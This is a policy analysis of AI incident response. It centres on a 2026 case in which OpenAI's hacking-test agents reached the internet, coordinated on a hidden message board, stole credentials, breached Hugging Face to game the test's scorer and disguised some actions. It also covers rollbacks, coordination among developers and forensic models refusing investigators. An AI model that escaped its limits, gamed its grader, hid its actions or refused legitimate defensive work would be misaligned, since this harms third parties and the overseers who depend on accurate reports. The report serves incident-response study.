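Delay may have done the most harm in the month after a team saw the board and the forbidden internet access. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the attack trained while the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI thinks that finding such channels in training probably made using one a more obvious idea during the test. Closing the board in May might therefore have made the model less inclined to use such channels, as well as removing one of them, although OpenAI also found rare cases of agents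 improvising others.

By 27 June, the on-call staff had much better information. They knew the alert came from an ExploitGym run and that the agents were using the board, but they let the run continue. The table therefore counts the next eight days as a delay in deciding, though they could also be counted as a failure to recognise the problem. A hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working.

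The people who responded to the first alert, on 27 June, may also not have looked very far. The day before, agents had created two accounts with administrator powers on the internal service that hosted the board. Responders found an unauthorised user account on that service on 5 July, while investigating an outage. An equally thorough search on 27 June would probably have found the two administrator accounts.

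Staff responded quickly on 5 July. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that agents had used and rebuilt the service overnight. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Staff had repaired one flaw, but the same kind of agents were still working on the same kind of tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and still had a reason to look for another way to reach the internet. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the first board, so they had little reason to expect a second.

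OpenAI detected nothing for the next eleven days, during which the attack on Hugging Face began and ended. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. At 16:48, one created a new administrator account. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI doesn't say when they worked out which test was responsible, so we can't tell how much of that time staff spent recognising the problem and how much they spent deciding and acting.

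All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). OpenAI has not said whether that affected the decisions. A developer that drills only on weekday afternoons would not learn whether weekends affect its own decisions.

A faster response could have prevented the whole break-in at Hugging Face only if it had come before the early hours of 11 July. If OpenAI had stopped its tests within ten minutes of the alert on 19 July, it would have protected its own secrets, but Hugging Face had already lost its secrets by then. The decisions made on 27 June and 7 July mattered more to Hugging Face than anything OpenAI did after 13 July.

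### Why the plan didn't help

OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone used its AI Safety Incident Response Plan on 27 June or 5 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have" instead.

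Part of its explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who learns that an intruder is the company's own test may consider the case solved. Alignment researchers are familiar with models that cheat on tests, and OpenAI describes fighting this as a constant effort. Someone had to combine the two views to see that a group of cheating agents had become an intruder, and the plan did not make anyone responsible for that.

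The revised plan will define severity levels and the response each requires. OpenAI lists examples of behaviour that staff may have to escalate: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and attempts to defeat another organisation's security. The agents did all of these in July. The list would have helped then, but a future incident might involve behaviour that isn't on it.

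The company is also deciding who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. On 27 June, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which leaves unclear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI also has not said who approved the restart on 7 July. The authority to restart should be assigned as carefully as the authority to stop, because the pressure to get back to work is strongest just after a repair. Whoever approves a restart should have to ask whether the hole is closed, what the agents were trying to do, and whether they would still try it. OpenAI was more cautious after the July incident and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

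Better monitoring might have made up for some of this. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, mainly when staff used models for coding and during many of its large training runs. It did not run that software on the tests involved in the incident, although monitoring was among the most needed there because the tests measured dangerous skills with safeguards switched off. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools during training or testing.

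OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have given a day's warning. That might not have been enough, since staff had two weeks' warning on 27 June and even that was not enough.

### The 30-minute rule

The most important change for on-call staff is that they should pause an activity unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. This rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary.

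The reasoning is the same as for automatic circuit-breakers. Staff should pause when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the extra harm caused by waiting if it is, and *C* is the cost of pausing. In an invented example, pausing a test costs $30,000 in idle computers and lost work, while waiting until somebody is certain costs $600,000 if the alert is real. An engineer who knows that nine in ten such alerts are false should still pause, because the expected cost of waiting is 10% of $600,000, or $60,000, which is twice the cost of pausing.

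Taking half an hour to check an alert before pausing is useful if the check can dismiss many false alarms. If it dismisses two thirds of them, and nine in ten alerts are false, it avoids 60% of pauses and saves an average of $18,000 per alert. If real attackers do $20,000 of damage in half an hour, the wait costs an average of $2,000 per alert, so it is worth checking first. But if they can do $400,000 of damage in that time, the wait costs an average of $40,000, and staff should pause at once and check afterwards. An alert that the check doesn't dismiss has a one in four chance of being real, up from one in ten before the check.

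A response within half an hour would have been quick enough in July. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and did not run commands on any of the company's servers until 16:07, more than eleven hours later. If agents acted faster, the response would have to be faster too. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

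Whether the rule would have changed what happened on 27 June depends on the alert's severity rating. Staff had little doubt that the activity was real, but they seem to have been wrong about *L*, the harm that would follow if they let it continue. The rule works well when staff doubt that an alert is real, because they must pause unless they can rule the danger out. It accounts for doubt about *L* only through the alert's severity level. If the monitoring system had rated the alert as most severe, staff would have had to pause, since they could not have called it false. If the system had given it a lower rating, the rule would not have applied and the test could have continued.

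On 19 July the rule might have helped a good deal. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. With another 30 minutes for checking, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents were reading the stored secrets. But staff could only have paused the right activity if they knew which test had caused the alert, and OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

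Pausing in June would have delayed one test. After the incident, OpenAI paused a major stage of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company had other reasons for caution, including the abilities of its next model, and nobody could have predicted such a long delay on 27 June. Still, an estimate of *L* that covers only the computers in front of the engineer will usually be too low.

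The rule's success depends on how often these alerts are false, which OpenAI has not published. If staff have to stop work for false alarms every night, they will be tempted to accept weak evidence that an alert is false, or managers will raise the threshold for calling an alert severe.

### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face also had trouble rating an alert. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the attack, and an AI system combined them correctly. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the company's technical timeline, the system then rated the danger too low to alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, when fewer people are likely to notice a low-priority warning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches somebody within minutes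 on any day of the week.

About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the agents' last recorded action, so faster recognition could have saved at most that much time. Once the security team was involved, it found the component that had let the agents in, shut it down and cut off access to the internal network. The company later rebuilt the affected systems from scratch. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies shared their findings.

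Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a record of more than 17,000 actions. Commercial models, which Forlini (2026) identifies in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff replaced them with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own hardware, so they did not have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

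Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days. This is the company's own estimate, and it compares using AI with not using it. It doesn't measure the benefit of having a model ready beforehand, because Hugging Face had none ready and had to switch models during the investigation. The company has not said how much time it lost to the refusals.

The analysis also made the response more complete. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff eventually recovered. They found the rest after GLM-5.2 helped them decode the agents' disguised data. A company that cancelled only the credentials it found in the first search could have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for systems the agents had not entered, so it did not rely on the search alone.

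Hugging Face advises vetting such a model beforehand, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* recommends also naming it in the response plan and testing it. In a useful test, on-call staff would run the model on real attack data from an old case, without a specialist's help and on a machine that an intruder in the main network could not reach.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because its business is hosting downloadable models. A hospital or small software firm might have neither the hardware to run such a model nor anyone who knew how to set it up. Such organisations could instead ask a provider in advance for access with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access through its programme for trusted defenders, but only after the attack. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in recommending downloadable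 models, although the refusals it describes would hinder any investigator.

An AI investigator can also make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents under investigation had also disguised some of their actions. OpenAI says the attempts at this that it saw did not affect the logs its monitors read. Investigators would therefore benefit from preparing records that the agents can't alter and having people ready to check a sample of the AI's conclusions.

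### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack.

That day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and made a routine request for the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The connection became clear once the companies compared their evidence. They might have done this sooner if their security teams had already known and trusted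 each other, but OpenAI had no evidence of its own to compare until the alert on 19 July.

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, only a day after finding the connection, but its first account left out a lot. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement did not say that the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. A week later, the company added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. It revealed the message board on 5 August at Black Hat. The technical report of 26 August includes the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, but Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk does not.

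The explanation for the break-in also changed. Both companies at first thought the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

An early announcement is still worth making because it lets other companies start checking their own systems. But anyone who judged OpenAI's response in July would not have known about the two earlier chances to stop the tests. The first review of the Manchester bombing also missed facts that emerged only later.

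### The UK's test a week later

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem on the morning of 28 July 2026. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI says the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team quickly found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related tests.

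This differs from OpenAI's response on 27 June in two important ways. The people who looked at the alert had run the test themselves, so they could judge whether the behaviour was normal. And once they had traced the alert to their own test, they treated that as a reason to stop.

This comparison makes the institute look better than it should, though. OpenAI had announced its own incident only a week earlier, so the institute's staff had just been warned. Tor traffic is also easier to recognise as abnormal during a test than suspicious activity on an internal network. Even so, the institute's monitoring did not make everything obvious at the time. Its later investigation of 122 runs of the same challenge found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs, according to a passage quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier,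 2026). Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The developer of the open-source project refused the malicious change, and the institute has found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases and is adding real-time monitoring to future tests. So neither organisation was watching its agents closely enough during the tests.

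### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. Wijk and colleagues were more independent because OpenAI did not pay them, although it gave them free use of its models. They spent six days at the company and could read the agents' original reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's report, so they can't confirm its account of what staff knew on 27 June or 5 July.

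Some of OpenAI's account still deserves trust. OpenAI and Hugging Face have different interests, and their records agree on the main dates of the attack. OpenAI also had little to gain from revealing that on-call staff had let the test continue. The reasons it gives are harder to check than the dates. It hasn't released the messages between responders, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. An investigation of a response plan would involve interviewing the people on call and reading what they wrote at the time.

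The Hugging Face incident showed that a developer can have a response plan, working alarms and capable engineers, and still let a dangerous test continue after tracing an alarm to it. This one case is enough to show that having a plan doesn't prove a developer is ready. It doesn't show that the plan was useless, because incidents the plan helped to contain early would probably not have led to a 37-page public report. It also doesn't show how often other developers miss similar warnings, or whether OpenAI's new rules will work.

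OpenAI could test the rules further with an unannounced drill, by adding a realistic fake alert to the real ones on a Sunday morning. The details would have to differ from those of 27 June, since everyone at the company now knows the right response to that case.

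## How quickly can a developer withdraw or roll back a model?

OpenAI could have stopped its July 2026 tests without inconveniencing anyone outside the company. A model the public already uses is harder to stop because millions of people may rely on it. Its faults also tend to show up as slightly worse answers, which don't set off an alarm. Developers have reversed enough faulty changes for us to compare how long they took to notice a problem with how long they took to fix it.

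### Steps short of withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of what a developer can do about a dangerous model after releasing it. It lists restrictions on who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, followed by complete shutdown. A developer can combine these measures and can usually begin with a mild one.

A developer's quickest step is often to change the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each user's message, because the model itself stays the same. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that its model Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company changed the prompt, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). But a model may not follow a new instruction reliably, and the instruction can have side effects.

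A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. It can block the genetic sequence of a virus, for instance, or send a request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it changed the policy a day after the launch. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Hidden restrictions make faults harder to find, because customers who report worse answers can't tell whether a bug or a policy caused them.

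A developer can also switch off a single feature, such as web browsing or the ability to act without permission. According to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026), large technology companies withdrew several AI features within days of launch in the summer of 2026. A developer can instead restrict access, by blocking users who misuse the model or allowing only approved users. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that finds people using its model for a political destabilisation campaign and cuts the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

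Sometimes the milder steps won't work. In another of their hypothetical cases, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

Later work has mostly added detail to this list. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that the measures need thresholds for when to use them and continuous monitoring to detect when a model crosses one. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still had no detailed, usable plans for incidents after release.

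### What a rollback involves

Restoring an earlier version ends many ordinary software outages. For an AI model, staff must restore much more than the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because its answers also depend on the system prompt, the filters, the settings for choosing each word, and the software that routes requests to servers. Staff need a record of which versions of these parts worked together. If they restore old weights but keep a prompt written for the new model, they get a combination that nobody has tested.

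They also need computers to run the old version on. Suppose a model occupies *N* servers and the company has *S* spare ones. Staff load the old version onto the spare servers, move some users there, then reuse the servers this frees. If each round takes *r* hours, the whole rollback takes:

(*N* ÷ *S*) × *r*

If a model runs on 10,000 servers and 1,000 more are spare, the developer can roll back 1,000 servers at a time. At two hours a round, the rollback would take 20 hours. With 5,000 spare servers it would take four, but few companies would leave so much expensive hardware idle. They could instead pause less urgent work, such as training, and use those servers for the rollback.

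Moving users to the old version in stages is slower than moving them all at once, but it lets staff stop if that version has trouble with the current load. Finally, staff have to check that the fault is gone, ideally by repeating on the live service the test that first revealed it.

### GPT-4o flatters its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

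OpenAI describes rolling back a ChatGPT update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched the early results for two days and were sure by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and on Tuesday OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

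Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. The standard tests looked good, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

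The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. The testers' unease was the more independent evidence, but we can't tell how much weight it deserved without knowing how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

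OpenAI promised to block future releases if a model behaved badly, even when the measurements looked good. In September 2026 it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The promise may have had little to do with that decision, but a developer that stops a model before release doesn't have to move customers back to an earlier one.

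### Grok's sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software behind Grok's account on X, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that it noticed the posts the next morning and disabled the account's replies after the change had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. If staff noticed before noon, Grok kept posting for at least three more hours.

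xAI then removed instructions a few at a time to see which ones caused the behaviour. It blamed old lines that the update had brought back by mistake, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a deliberate change a few days earlier, when xAI added a published instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If both contributed, reversing only the accidental change might have left part of the fault in place.

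Staff could have switched off the replies as soon as they saw the first posts, without settling any of this first. Silencing a chatbot for an afternoon does little harm. In 2016, Microsoft also took 16 hours to withdraw Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post abuse.

### Three faults in Claude

Faults that make a model slightly worse take much longer to find. Anthropic describes three that overlapped in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

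- From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code.
- From about the same day, a change to the software that picks each word exposed a hidden bug, so that the most likely word sometimes disappeared from the choices.

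The misrouting at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% for an hour two days later. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no good way to connect them with recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

An example shows why 0.8% is so hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and 30% of those sent to the wrong servers. The overall error rate rises to 10.16% when 0.8% of requests go astray, and to 13.2% when 16% do. To make a rise of size *d* twice as large as its usual random variation, where *p* is the normal error rate, a tester needs about this many questions:

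4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Detecting the smaller rise would take about 140,000 questions, and detecting the larger would take about 350. When the fault became 20 times as common, it could be detected with 1/400 as many questions. A faster response team could have done little about the misrouting in early August, but a test comparing one group of servers with another might have found it.

Anthropic stopped the stray characters on 2 September, the same day it identified the cause. It fixed the routing on 4 September but took until 18 September to install the fix everywhere. It reversed the word-picking change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, dates the word-picking fault in Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could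 not reproduce the fault there. This was a good use of rollback, because a developer can reverse a change without first proving that it caused the fault.

None of these faults was in the weights, so restoring older weights would not have fixed them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and every change has to work on all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and continuous tests of answer quality on the live service.

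### Rollbacks in 2026

Those measures did not prevent another series of faults the next spring, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights were again unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic knew what it had changed, but it first tried to make the setting easier to find. Most users left the setting unchanged, and the company restored the old default on 7 April, after a delay spent mainly on deciding what to do.

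On 26 March, an update to Claude Code was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later step instead, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

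On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions, after several weeks of tests had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

The fastest large withdrawal of 2026 followed a US government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an order to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed (Willison, 2026). According to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. By the end of the day it had disabled both models for all customers, but its other models stayed available.

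The order concerned only some users, so restricting them would in principle have been enough, but Anthropic apparently had no way to do that in time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. Such checks would be intrusive, but without them a developer may have to choose between breaking such an order and cutting off all users.

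Restoring the models took 19 days. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the government was worried because Amazon had reported a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes, but two agencies judged the changes inadequate, and several agency heads had to approve the next attempt before the models returned on 1 July. O'Brien and colleagues had described a similar case in medicine, in which AstraZeneca could pause a vaccine trial at once but needed regulators in five countries to approve restarting it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that proposals California unveiled in November include emergency shutdowns, so more orders of this kind are possible.

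### Noticing takes longer than reversing

The table shows how long each company took to understand that it had a problem and how long it then took to reverse the change. Where a company has not published the two times separately, the table gives the total.

| Fault | Time to notice | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | About 3 days | Prompt change the same day, rollback within 2 days |
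| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Overnight | At least 3 hours, if noticed before noon |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | 24 days until complaints jumped | 6 days to the first fix, 14 more to finish installing it |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | 8 days | Same day |
| Claude word-picking, August 2025 | Not published | 10 to 18 days in total |
| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Complaints came "soon after" | 34 days in total |
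| Claude Code forgetfulness, March 2026 | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days in total |
| Claude Code word limit, April 2026 | Not published | 4 days in total |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Ordered by the government | Same day |

Once staff knew what to reverse and had decided to do it, the reversal usually took a day or two at most. The long delays came from failing to notice the fault or find its cause, or from hoping a milder fix would work. Obvious faults took hours or days to notice, and subtle ones took weeks. OpenAI would have prevented its incident by believing its testers, whereas halving its 24-hour rollback would have saved half a day.

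All these times come from the companies, which also decide which faults to write about. The table omits faults that nobody has noticed, which would have the longest delays. Most of the cases involve poor or offensive answers. If a model were helping someone build a weapon, there might be no annoyed users to report it, so the developer would depend much more on its own monitoring.

### Customers and users who object

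Microsoft withdrew Tay within hours, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, within three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few businesses had come to depend on either, and fear that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more on them. The withdrawal of Fable 5 doesn't show whether they are right, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic had no choice about withdrawing it.

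Rolling back a model may break the software of customers who have adapted to the new version. Even a repair can disrupt customers' software. After Anthropic fixed the software that picks its models' words, it told customers that they might benefit from readjusting one of their own settings. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a fallback with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could hurt someone. The fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator, and the contract would allow the developer to impose it.

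People can also be attached to the old version. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the model as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. OpenAI had kept the old model in working order, so reversing the decision was easy. Months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

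But GPT-4o had known problems, and restoring it brought them back. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that by then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. That summary, which is AI-generated, presents the withdrawal as a response to the harm, whereas OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, probably including some of those most dependent on the model. Withdrawing it suddenly could distress them, but a slower withdrawal would prolong their use of a model that might be hurting them.

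An old version may also lack protection against attacks that people have discovered since, and going back to it loses the new version's improvements. OpenAI's April update was also meant to make better use of fresh information and of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and the rollback removed those changes along with the bad ones. Developers can avoid this by testing each change separately, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt, but staff may not have time.

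### What a rollback leaves behind

Before a developer rolls back a model, an agent running on it may already have sent an email, deleted a database or paid a bill. Responders need a log of what the agent did, and they have to repair the effects of each action separately, if they can. They also have to decide what to do with half-finished tasks, since an older model that works from the faulty agent's notes could continue its mistakes.

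Stored information can also make a fault persist. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this was common. Grok's posts continued to cause problems after the change that produced them had ended. About a week later, Grok 4 gave bizarre answers when people asked for its surname, because it searched the internet and found a meme about the time Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had to change the prompt to stop this.

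None of these measures works reliably once other people have the weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly downloadable models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. A developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the faulty one. This would reach people who want a safe model or who use one through a large provider, but someone misusing the model can keep the old copy, as can anyone who has stolen the weights. The last reliable chance to withdraw an open model is therefore before its release, and a rollback plan can't replace testing at that stage.

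### What to prepare

Noticing the fault took longest, so better detection would shorten most of these incidents. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, releases risky changes gradually, and has more of its staff use the same version as the public. Gradual release also makes reversal easier, because most users are still on the old version when a fault appears. But a fault that affects few people is harder to see, so the developer must compare users on the new version with everyone else and wait long enough for a difference to show.

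A rollback also requires a complete copy of the old version, hardware ready to run it, and engineers who know how to move the traffic. A document can't supply these, but it can record which weights, prompts and settings belong together, and list recent changes beside the times of complaints, a list Anthropic lacked in August 2025. It can also specify who may switch off a feature at night, which customers must be phoned first, and what evidence would justify turning the model back on. Brennen's containment plan, written before release, would be a natural place for this information.

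The authority to act matters most for faults like Grok's, where the remedy was obvious and easy. O'Brien and colleagues mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a stop. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer service staff can take a defective product off sale. An AI developer could let any on-call engineer silence a chatbot's public account, but leave the decision to withdraw a model that hospitals use to someone more senior.

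A developer can test much of a rollback without waiting for a fault. During a quiet hour each month, it could move 1% of users back to the previous version, time every step, and then return them to the current one. If the old prompt is missing or there are too few spare servers, staff would find out while the current model was still working.

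## Can competing AI developers coordinate in an emergency?

A developer can withdraw its own model but not a competitor's, and both may have the same weakness. In 2023, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues used openly downloadable models to find strings of odd-looking characters that got chatbots to answer dangerous requests. The strings also worked on models from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally on Anthropic's. The researchers told the companies before publishing. If criminals had found the strings first, a company that noticed the attack and fixed its own model would have protected only its own users.

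An emergency like this could require four kinds of cooperation. Companies would need to warn one another of the shared weakness. They might need to trace an incident across several companies' records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did once they compared evidence. They might need to restrict similar models at the same time. An affected company might also need to borrow staff or computing power, for instance to run an old version of a model while it repairs the new one.

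Issuing a warning takes little effort. Joint restrictions are a much greater burden on developers and work only if nearly all of them take part, because attackers can switch to any model still available. If each of *n* companies independently restricts its model with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do so is *p*ⁿ. For six companies that are each 90% likely to act, that is 53%. Nobody can restrict a model that people have already downloaded, so joint restrictions help only when the closed models are clearly better at the dangerous task than the downloadable ones.

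Trade secrets make it awkward for AI developers to borrow staff or servers from rivals. An engineer who helps a rival may see its unreleased work, and someone could copy a model that runs on borrowed servers. But Anthropic already rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which also make models, so a contract for extra capacity in an emergency may be easier to arrange than a loan of staff.

### Why each company does too little

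In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have planned how to prevent harm but not how they would respond together if prevention failed. The benefits of preparing a joint response are spread across society, but the cost falls on the company that slows its development, narrows its product or keeps staff on standby.

A developer can gain more by leaving preparation for joint emergencies to its competitors than by sharing the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing costs a company $5 million a year and reduces the expected losses of each of six developers, including itself, by $2 million, and everyone else's by $20 million. A company that prepares alone loses $3 million a year. If all six prepare, each spends $5 million and saves $12 million, for a net gain of $7 million. But if one company leaves preparation to the other five,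 it saves $10 million and spends nothing.

In general, if preparation costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* companies and *e* to everyone else combined, a company acting alone will prepare only if *b* > *c*. The companies as a group benefit if *nb* > *c*, and society benefits if *nb* + *e* > *c*. An agreement among the companies could lead them to prepare whenever *nb* > *c*, but they would still ignore *e*, the largest benefit in the example.

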